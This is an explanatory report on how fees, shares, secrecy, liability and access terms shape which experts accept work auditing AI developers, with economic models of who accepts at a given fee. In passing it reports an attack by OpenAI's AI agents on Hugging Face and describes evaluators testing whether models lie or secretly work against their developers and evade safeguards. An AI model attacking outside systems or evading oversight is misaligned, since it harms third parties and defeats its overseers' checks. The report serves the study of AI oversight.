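# Paying outside expert auditors, and how pay affects who accepts the work

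## What outside auditors do and why their pay matters

An external auditor is a person or organisation outside a company that checks the company's claims or practices and reports a conclusion. Investors rely on auditors because they cannot inspect a company's books themselves. Judges, journal editors and regulators consult outside experts for a similar reason, since they must decide matters they lack the knowledge or access to check. Nearly all these experts have other work and may decline, so the fee and other terms affect who accepts and therefore whose judgement others rely on.

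Frontier developers, the companies that build some of the most capable AI models, are new to outside audits. In 2026 several promised to let outsiders check their safety work, and Illinois made yearly audits mandatory from 2028. Perhaps a few hundred people do this kind of checking full time.

### Five kinds of outside expert

Financial auditors examine a company's accounts and the records behind them, and give an opinion on whether the accounts present its finances fairly. By law, listed companies must publish audited accounts every year, but they normally choose and pay the audit firm themselves, an arrangement called "auditee pays".

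Expert witnesses give a court their opinion on a technical matter, such as the cause of a death or the value of a business. In common-law countries, one side usually hires them. Judges can appoint experts too, but Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to appoint only someone who consents to act.

Journal referees read submitted manuscripts and advise the editor whether to publish them. Most are unpaid, and when one declines, the editor asks the next person on the list.

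AI evaluators are outside bodies that test AI models or investigate an AI company's safety work, whether or not they issue a formal audit opinion. They typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some test what the system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned, and still others examine the company's safety procedures. An embedded evaluator has staff who work inside the company for a period, with access to internal systems and people.

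*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of "audit". Auditors must verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, and they must have deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks and takes much of what company staff say at face value. It might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the next level, auditors spend months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by reproducing the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more. The two highest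 levels were not yet feasible when they wrote.

Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults they find. The work resembles penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own computers. Some earn an hourly wage or a contract fee, while others work for bug bounties, rewards that the developer pays only for reports of qualifying faults.

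| Role | Who asks | Who usually pays | May the expert refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | The company, usually through its board | The same company | Yes; a firm can decline a client or resign |
| Expert witness | One side in the case, or the judge | The side that hired the expert; the parties or public funds if the judge did | Yes, before agreeing to act |
| Journal referee | The editor | Usually nobody | Yes, without giving a reason |
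| AI evaluator | Usually the developer, sometimes a government | Donors, developers or taxpayers | Yes, though a refusal may cost the evaluator access to later models |
| Red-teamer | The developer, or a contractor working for it | The developer | Yes |

### Reservation fee, adverse selection and moral hazard

A reservation fee is the lowest payment at which a given expert will accept a given piece of work. If a piano teacher who likes to keep her Sundays free would teach an extra Sunday lesson for $80 but not for a dollar less, her reservation fee for that lesson is $80. The fee depends on both the person and the job, so she might play at a friend's wedding for nothing. Her reservation fee equals the value of what she gives up by accepting the work, minus the value of whatever she enjoys or gains from it apart from the money.

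Some people gladly do a task as a favour but lose interest once money is involved, an effect economists call crowding out. This complicates the simple account, in which a higher fee can only increase the number who accept.

Adverse selection occurs when the terms a buyer offers attract mainly less able people, because able people have better alternatives and the buyer cannot tell the two groups apart. A homeowner who advertises a low flat price for rewiring a kitchen will hear mostly from electricians with gaps in their schedules, because the good ones are busier and do not reply. Both conditions matter. If the best electricians were no busier than the rest, the low price would bring fewer replies but not worse ones. If the homeowner could judge their work beforehand, she would turn the poor ones away and know that she had to offer more.

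Brundage and colleagues also warn of adverse selection among AI developers, where careful companies pay for safety work while careless ones make the same claims for less money, and customers cannot tell them apart. They propose audits as a remedy. But buyers of audits may be no better at judging auditors than customers are at judging AI companies, in which case adverse selection could also occur among auditors.

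Moral hazard occurs when someone who has accepted the work puts in less effort or care because this is hard to observe. For example, a dog walker who has charged for an hour may bring the dog home after twenty-five minutes if the owner is at the office. Even an excellent dog walker might do this, and a higher price for the hour would not by itself keep her out longer.

### Enough experts, able experts, truthful experts

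People who complain that low pay ruins audits may mean that too few experts accept the work, that good experts decline it, or that those who accept don't report their findings truthfully. People often treat these as one complaint, though they require different evidence and different remedies.

Suppose a regulator needs eight reviewers and writes to forty people, ten of whom are outstanding. At the fee on offer, eight accept, one of them outstanding. Every seat is filled, but only one in eight of the panel is outstanding, compared with one in four of the people approached, so the fee has put off the best more than the rest. If the regulator doubles the fee, twenty accept, five of them outstanding. It can seat all five if it can recognise quality, but should expect to seat only two if it picks eight of the twenty at random. Most of the benefit of the higher fee therefore depends on how well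 the regulator can choose among the people who accept. These figures also don't show whether any of the reviewers will report what they really found.

A shortage of skilled auditors and auditors' financial dependence on their clients can occur separately. The evaluation non-profit METR has raised substantial funds and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, but according to Business Standard it has still struggled to hire enough researchers. Large financial audit firms have plenty of skilled accountants, yet auditors failed investors at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues treat both cases as warnings of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. More money would have done little to prevent these failures. A larger fee from the audited company can even make matters worse, because the auditor then has more to lose by displeasing it.

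### How large the field of AI evaluation is

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI had "only a few hundred full-time employees" in total. They used public staff figures, which showed 21 to 50 people at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, and more than 100 technical staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has a smaller American counterpart. The largest of these employers is a government body, so the number of people a company could retain is probably much lower than the total.

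The estimate is rough and narrow. It covers specialised non-profits and government institutes, so it omits the consultancies and contractors that also evaluate AI systems, such as Booz Allen, and auditors in conventional computer security, which is a mature trade. The field has also been growing. The evaluation company Vals AI went from 8 employees to about 30 during 2025, according to newmoney's Greek-language article *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR in the autumn of 2026 that the field consisted of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

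Buyers who insist on independent auditors have even fewer people to choose from. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, said he joined after it ended. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies at some point. Many also hold shares in them, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding everyone who does would leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar a company's shareholders from leading its audit but let them help if they disclose their holdings.

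### Where the new demand comes from

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits by law. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. From 2028, developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). They must publish the audit reports in summarised and redacted form and share them with the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). TechNet, an industry coalition,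 objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments, as WTOP News reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

Accounts of the New York and California laws differ. WTOP News reported that New York's act requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, whereas Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement in either state. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, provides for a public state register in which auditors enrol. The register can help buyers find auditors, but it does not require any developer to hire one.

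At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the signatories agreed to four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The signatories did not settle on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. By late November, two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies.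 Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) noted that it was still undecided who would license the auditors and who would pay them.

In Europe, the demand comes through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluations. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Brundage and colleagues read this commitment as binding only if a signatory can find qualified assessors. A company that offers pay or other terms too poor to attract any could therefore have no outside evaluation and still comply with the Code.

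Brundage and colleagues thought that existing organisations could not audit every frontier developer at the highest levels of assurance, but that broad coverage at the lower levels was probably achievable if the field recruited from elsewhere, such as academia and large professional firms. Whether such people accept the work will depend on more than the fee. In November 2026 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors, two months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee-like access". Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI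 replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

AI evaluators have less bargaining power than scarce experts usually do, because only the developer can give them access to the unreleased models they need to test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms to them". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the company's Astra model before its public release, although under the standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more are often needed. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days.

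## What an AI expert gives up to take audit work

An AI researcher who takes on an audit loses the pay she could have earned elsewhere. She may also have to sell shares, wait before changing jobs, keep what she learns secret and risk a lawsuit. The lowest fee she would accept must make up for all of this, minus the value to her of whatever the work offers besides money, such as a look at models nobody outside the company has seen.

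### Lost pay

METR, a non-profit, advertises salaries of up to $503,000, which gives an idea of what non-profits must now offer. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" and adds a matching pension contribution of up to 8% of salary. But AI developers can also give their staff shares, which a non-profit cannot do. In October 2026, Reuters described these companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. For an employee who expects a listing, the shares she would forfeit by leaving may be worth more to her than her salary.

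Governments find it even harder to match developers' pay. In a report on how the US government could call in AI experts during a crisis, the Institute for Law and AI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries would cost too much and would probably exceed existing pay ceilings. It describes the teams at federal bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute, as typically small and overextended. The UK institute and the EU's AI Office also depend on public budgets and have no shares to offer. In the United States, experts may also have to wait to start, because even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months and a top-secret clearance can take more than a year. Those who turn down other work in the meantime lose that income.

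Suppose a researcher at an AI developer earns $500,000 a year in salary and another $500,000 in shares. These figures are illustrative, not an estimate of typical pay. If she works 225 days a year, she earns about $4,440 a day. A buyer who tried to match her pay but counted only her salary would offer about $2,220 a day. If she left to freelance and found only 150 days of paid work a year, she would need about $6,670 a day to earn the same.

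A team of six such people working for four months would cost $2 million before overheads, or $1 million at the salary-only rate. Brundage and colleagues guessed that an audit at their second level of assurance would cost $1 million or more in total. Unless auditors accept much less than this imaginary researcher earns, audits will cost well over $1 million.

Many potential auditors earn much less than AI developers pay. Brundage and colleagues point to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who have many of the necessary technical skills and could use the extra income. For a doctoral student, $1,000 a day would be a large raise. A buyer needs to match developers' pay only for people who would otherwise work at a developer. Some tasks, such as working out what happened during a training run from the company's internal records, may well require those people, but a good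 academic could do plenty of the other work in an audit.

### Whether the shortage is of money or talent

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that her organisation was held back by a lack of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard. METR's finances partly support this. It had about 35 employees at the time and has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. Paying all 35 the top advertised salary would cost $17.6 million a year, so the commitments would cover about four years of salaries if METR spent them on nothing else.

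Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers with relevant skills, working on safety, security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), according to the Institute for Law and AI. Perhaps hardly any of them would leave for any salary METR could offer, because they like their colleagues or think they can do more good at the developers. Or perhaps more of them would leave if METR also made up for the shares they would lose. If METR paid everyone the $1 million in the example above, its $71 million would last about two years instead of four, and less if the higher pay attracted new staff. METR could therefore have enough money for its current plans but too little to outbid the developers.

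METR's hiring records could largely settle whether pay keeps AI experts from taking audit work. If many candidates pass its tests and then take jobs at AI developers, pay or shares are probably part of the reason. If few candidates pass, higher pay would help only if it attracted better applicants. The tests are demanding and can include a coding screen, take-home work, technical interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays candidates for the work tests and the trial.

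Even if higher pay filled METR's vacancies, it might not relieve the field's shortage of evaluators. If METR doubled its salaries and hired from Apollo Research or the UK institute, the total number of evaluators would stay the same. That number grows only when people leave developers or when newcomers learn the work, and learning takes time. High pay may be necessary, because few people will give up half their income, but it may not be enough. Brundage and colleagues propose training newcomers on the job in teams drawn from several organisations. They also propose a tiered accreditation programme in which people without accreditation could still do limited tasks such as technical analysis.

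### Shares, cooling-off periods and work for other companies

A shareholder may gain from a favourable audit report, so Brundage and colleagues hold that auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, as is standard in financial auditing. But a strict ban would exclude many former employees who still own shares, including some of the people who know most about how a developer trains and tests its models. They often cannot sell their shares to become eligible, because many developers are still private companies, whose shares are hard to sell at short notice.

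Suppose a former employee owns $1 million of shares in the company under audit and can sell them only at 20% below their value. Selling costs her $200,000. Over a four-month audit of 75 working days, this raises the lowest daily fee she would accept by about $2,670. Over a ten-day job, it raises that fee by $20,000, which nobody hiring an auditor is likely to pay. The Institute for Law and AI found the same problem in government, where few experts want to sell their holdings for a short appointment.

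As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues bar shareholders only from leading an audit. The lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the conclusions, must also disclose any indirect conflicts. Indirect holdings need separate rules because many developers are in stock-market indices, either directly or through a company that owns part of them. An auditor whose pension includes an ordinary index fund may therefore own a small part of the company she is auditing.

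This compromise keeps shareholders' expertise available, but a lead auditor with no shares could serve as a front for a subcontractor who has many and does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say it exists under any conflict-of-interest rule. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead auditor a reason to check the subcontractor's work, though she may lack the inside knowledge to check it well.

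Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits, impose a different cost. If the million-dollar researcher must wait six months before joining a developer and earns half her usual pay in the meantime, she loses $250,000. The rule costs the most for people developers are eager to hire, and nothing for an academic who never wanted to work at one. If a long wait would exclude too many recent employees, Brundage and colleagues would let them work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

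Evaluators may also have to turn down work for other developers. Reuters reported that in talks over embedded evaluations, the parties discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. How much work evaluators would lose depends on whether the ban applied to individuals or to whole organisations. METR, for example, assessed risks involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise in 2026. If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could perhaps place a separate team at each company, but a ban on whole organisations would force it to choose one.

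An organisation-wide ban would also make it harder for evaluators that charge fees to avoid depending on one client. In other fields, regulators and professional bodies have treated a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI can stay below those limits, because there are so few frontier developers. Staying below them would be even harder for an evaluator allowed to work for only one developer at a time, unless it had plenty of other business.

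A large consultancy's other business with an AI company can be a conflict of interest when it audits that company. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture would have to give up that business to meet the letter's condition, and an ordinary audit fee probably wouldn't make up for the loss.

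### Secrecy and the right to publish

Researchers build their reputations on what they publish, and evaluators depend on people believing their reports. Limits on publication therefore harm the expert as well as the public. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly moved on.

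Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors in September, which include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

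The companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Their training methods are worth a great deal to competitors, and a detailed account of an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker. Technology companies generally forbid outside firms to share confidential information. But the details a company most wants to protect are sometimes the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this can lead to arguments and redactions.

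METR's earlier work gives some idea of how such restrictions operate. It reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted 9. METR then removed a passage from its account about how OpenAI had responded to a request for clear criteria on when a model counts as highly dangerous. OpenAI had asked for the removal because the passage referred to differences between a confidential draft and the published paper. METR said that its conclusions had not changed. METR (2026) reported similar terms for its later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post.

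When METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. An expert on a fixed fee for two days would have earned a third of the agreed daily rate. The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

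This self-restraint may matter more than any contract clause, because a company does not need to forbid criticism if evaluators fear they won't be invited back after criticizing it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence and served as a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

### OpenAI's terms in November 2026

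OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, set out protocols for the company's four embedded assessors. The protocols cover on-site work, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The newsletter thezvi collected the details that OpenAI and the assessors announced.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
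| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two published reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
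| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI; a further eight weeks or so planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, in order to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a company can protect its secrets without having a veto over an auditor's conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but it may not ask for this simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose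 the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Critics objected more to limits on what the assessors could see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such employees are unlikely to volunteer anything awkward. Von Arx argued that outside researchers discover their blind spots by talking to staff.

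OpenAI said it was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, but conceded in its announcement that METR's assessment was narrower than the one METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR had written in October that independent experiments would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. A researcher who left a developer to become an evaluator would probably lose access to much of the material she now studies, and a higher salary would not restore it.

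Experts may also have to work on site. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that members of its team would work at OpenAI's premises for the six weeks. That is easy enough for someone who lives nearby, but it may be a bigger obstacle than the fee for a professor with lectures to give or a parent who lives on another continent.

### Legal liability and safe harbours

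An auditor can also lose money after the work is done, for example if a critical report drives down a developer's share price and the company sues. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have much less capital than developers or insurers and could face liability far larger than their fees. Auditors might then reasonably refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, which most need independent checks.

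A small chance of a large claim can offset much of an auditor's fee. If an auditor faces a 1% chance of losing $20 million (both figures are again invented), the expected loss is $200,000, between one-third and two-thirds of the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues guess a basic audit costs. A small non-profit would probably worry more about bankruptcy than about this average. It would also have to pay lawyers even if it won the case.

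One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from certain legal claims if they follow stated practices. Brundage and colleagues propose one for auditors and researchers who test in good faith under disclosed rules, report faults responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. It would also stop developers from suspending these testers' accounts. Testers need this because checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack requires behaving rather like an attacker, which may break the company's terms of use.

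If a safe harbour is too broad, neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm that the audit should have caught, and the auditor would lose one reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues therefore oppose blanket immunity and would make auditors show, if a dispute arose, that they had met the safe harbour's conditions. Even without a law, developers can write permission to test and a promise not to retaliate into their own contracts. This would be a small burden for an honest company and could lower the fee that a cautious auditor asks for.

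### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

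OpenAI gave a different account, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their public letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said many of its researchers worked productively with outside groups. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the breach was, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

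If the three knowingly broke clear rules, other employees can avoid dismissal by following those rules. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for doing his job, anyone the company assigns to help an auditor has reason to say as little as possible. But even if OpenAI's account is true, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may become more guarded. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This is second-hand testimony from one party to the dispute, but employees too frightened to speak would be unlikely to say so publicly.

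Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR. Five weeks later, OpenAI instead named METR as one of its four assessors, though with a narrower task than METR had wanted.

### Documented refusals

Many people have explained why experts might refuse audit work, but there are few public examples of refusals. One is in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists the models Apollo has assessed. Apollo wrote there that it had "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The entry gives no reason, so it is not evidence that Apollo declined because of the pay or the terms.

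According to the newsletter thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. If so, some people in this field will forgo very large sums to stay outside a developer. But Goodfire went on to work with OpenAI on terms that the newsletter likened to contract work, so its refusal is weak evidence of what would make an expert turn down an audit.

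Most other evidence is about what people want or fear. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the evaluators' letter, which calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Reuters described these as minimum conditions. Yet all four organisations that OpenAI named in November accepted terms that critics considered far too narrow. They may have judged limited access better than none, or hoped to negotiate more later.

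Those four are also the organisations that accepted OpenAI's terms. One that found the terms unacceptable would not appear in the announcement, and it might have little to gain from publicising its refusal if it hoped for a better offer. Brundage and colleagues note that developers and evaluators generally negotiate individual contracts under strict confidentiality, and that developers sometimes do not disclose who their evaluators are. Experts could therefore have refused many times without any public record of it.

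## Predicting who accepts at a given fee

Experts rarely publicise their refusals, so anyone who sets a fee has to predict who will accept it. Economists have built simple models for this. In some, low pay leaves a buyer with less able experts, while in others it leaves the most committed ones. The models use the same condition for accepting work but make different assumptions about the experts.

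### The acceptance condition

An expert accepts when the fee plus the personal value of the work to her is at least the value of her best alternative. If f is the daily fee, v the personal value and r the value of the best alternative, all in dollars a day, she accepts when

f + v ≥ r

Her reservation fee is therefore r − v. Someone who could earn $2,000 a day elsewhere, and would give up $500 a day for the chance to study an unreleased model, accepts at $1,500 a day. Personal value can also be negative. If she has no interest in the model and would give up $500 a day to avoid the secrecy, she needs $2,500 a day.

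Let a be the chance that an expert finds a serious fault when there is one. The average ability of those who accept at fee f is

A(f) = (sum of a over everyone with r − v ≤ f) ÷ (number of people with r − v ≤ f)

Unless crowding out occurs, people who would have accepted the old fee also accept a higher one, and others join them. If n people with average ability A accepted at the old fee, and k newcomers have average ability m, the average changes by k(m − A)/(n + k). It therefore rises if the newcomers' average ability is above A and falls if it is below.

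Now suppose that more able people tend to earn more elsewhere, and that everyone values the work itself about equally. Each increase in the fee then attracts people with better alternatives, who are on average more able than those who had already accepted, so the average ability of those who accept rises. This can happen even if the link between ability and earnings is loose and a few brilliant people accept a low fee, as long as each new group's average is higher than the existing one.

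### Forty experts and four fees

Suppose there are forty experts in four groups of ten. The experts' chances of finding a serious fault are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 by group, and their reservation fees are $600, $1,000, $1,800 and $3,500 a day, respectively. At $1,000 a day, the two weaker groups accept, and their average chance of finding a serious fault is 0.30. At $3,500, everyone accepts, and the average is 0.50.

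Now suppose five of the ten best experts care enough about the work to accept $1,000 a day, although they could earn $3,500 elsewhere. The work itself is worth $2,500 a day to them, on top of the fee. At $1,000, the buyer now attracts 25 people with an average ability of 0.40.

| Daily fee | Number who accept | Average ability | Number who accept if five of the best would take $1,000 | Average ability in that case |
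|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| $1,000 | 20 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.40 |
| $1,800 | 30 | 0.40 | 35 | 0.46 |
| $3,500 | 40 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.50 |

A buyer who picks at random gains 0.20 by raising the fee from $1,000 to $3,500 in the original example, but only 0.10 if the five motivated experts exist. The higher fee attracts the other five top experts, along with ten people from the group below them. The buyer also pays the motivated experts $2,500 a day more than they needed.

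A better average does not by itself justify the higher fee. Five auditors at $3,500 cost $17,500 a day, and the same money would hire seventeen at $1,000. If every auditor had an independent chance of finding the fault, five people picked at random from all forty would miss it about 3% of the time. Seventeen of the cheaper experts, none of them motivated, would miss it only about 0.2% of the time. But auditors who learned the same methods tend to overlook the same things. If a fault is so subtle that only the best ten would recognise it, seventeen of the others will all miss it.

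### Testing the people who accept

In this example, no fee can raise the average above 0.50, the average of the whole pool, because the most a fee can do is get everyone to accept. To do better, the buyer has to choose well among those who accept.

Suppose the buyer needs five auditors and has a perfect test of ability. If the motivated experts don't exist, the best people available at $1,000 have an ability of 0.4, while at $3,500 the buyer can fill all five places with people at 0.8, so the higher fee doubles the quality of the panel. If the five motivated experts do exist, the buyer can use the test to pick them out at $1,000, and the higher fee doesn't improve the panel.

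Real tests make mistakes, so suppose 90% of the best experts and 30% of everyone else pass, and the buyer picks at random from those who pass. With the five motivated experts in the pool at $1,000, an average of 4.5 of them pass, along with 6 of the 20 others, and the average ability of those who pass is about 0.51. At $3,500, an average of 9 of the best experts and 9 of the others pass, and their average ability is 0.60. The higher fee again gets the buyer a better expert on average, though the improvement is smaller than it would be with no motivated experts.

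| How the buyer chooses five auditors | Average at $1,000, no motivated experts | Average at $1,000, five motivated experts | Average at $3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| With the imperfect test | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| With a perfect test | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Passing the imperfect test triples the odds that a candidate is one of the best, since 90% is three times 30%. The starting odds depend on the fee. With the motivated experts included, the odds at $1,000 are 5 to 20, and the test raises them to 15 to 20. At $3,500, they start at 10 to 30 and become even. Without the motivated experts, the odds at $1,000 are zero, and the test leaves them at zero.

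Testing can therefore replace higher pay only if some able people accept the lower fee. If none do, a good test makes higher pay more valuable, because the buyer can identify the able people the higher fee attracts. A higher fee adds 0.20 to average ability when the buyer chooses at random and 0.40 with a perfect test.

Where able people accept the lower fee, testing candidates is probably a cheaper way to get them than paying the higher one. Five auditors working for 75 days cost $937,500 more at $3,500 a day than at $1,000. A two-day trial for all 25 people who accept $1,000, paid at that rate, costs $50,000, plus whatever the buyer spends on designing and marking it. The buyer could plant faults in a test system and count how many each candidate finds. However, this would be a poor measure of skill at finding the kinds of fault the buyer had never thought of, which is partly what an outside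 auditor is hired to do.

A reliable test also lets the buyer vary the fee by person. The buyer could offer $3,500 only to top scorers and pay everyone else less. A public body with a fixed fee scale may be unable to do this even if it knows who the best candidates are.

### Why low fees may leave the less able

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how hidden quality can destroy a market that could have benefited everybody. His main example was used cars. Owners know whether their car is any good, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Since good and bad cars sell at the same price, the owners of good ones keep them, which lowers the average quality and the price buyers will pay.

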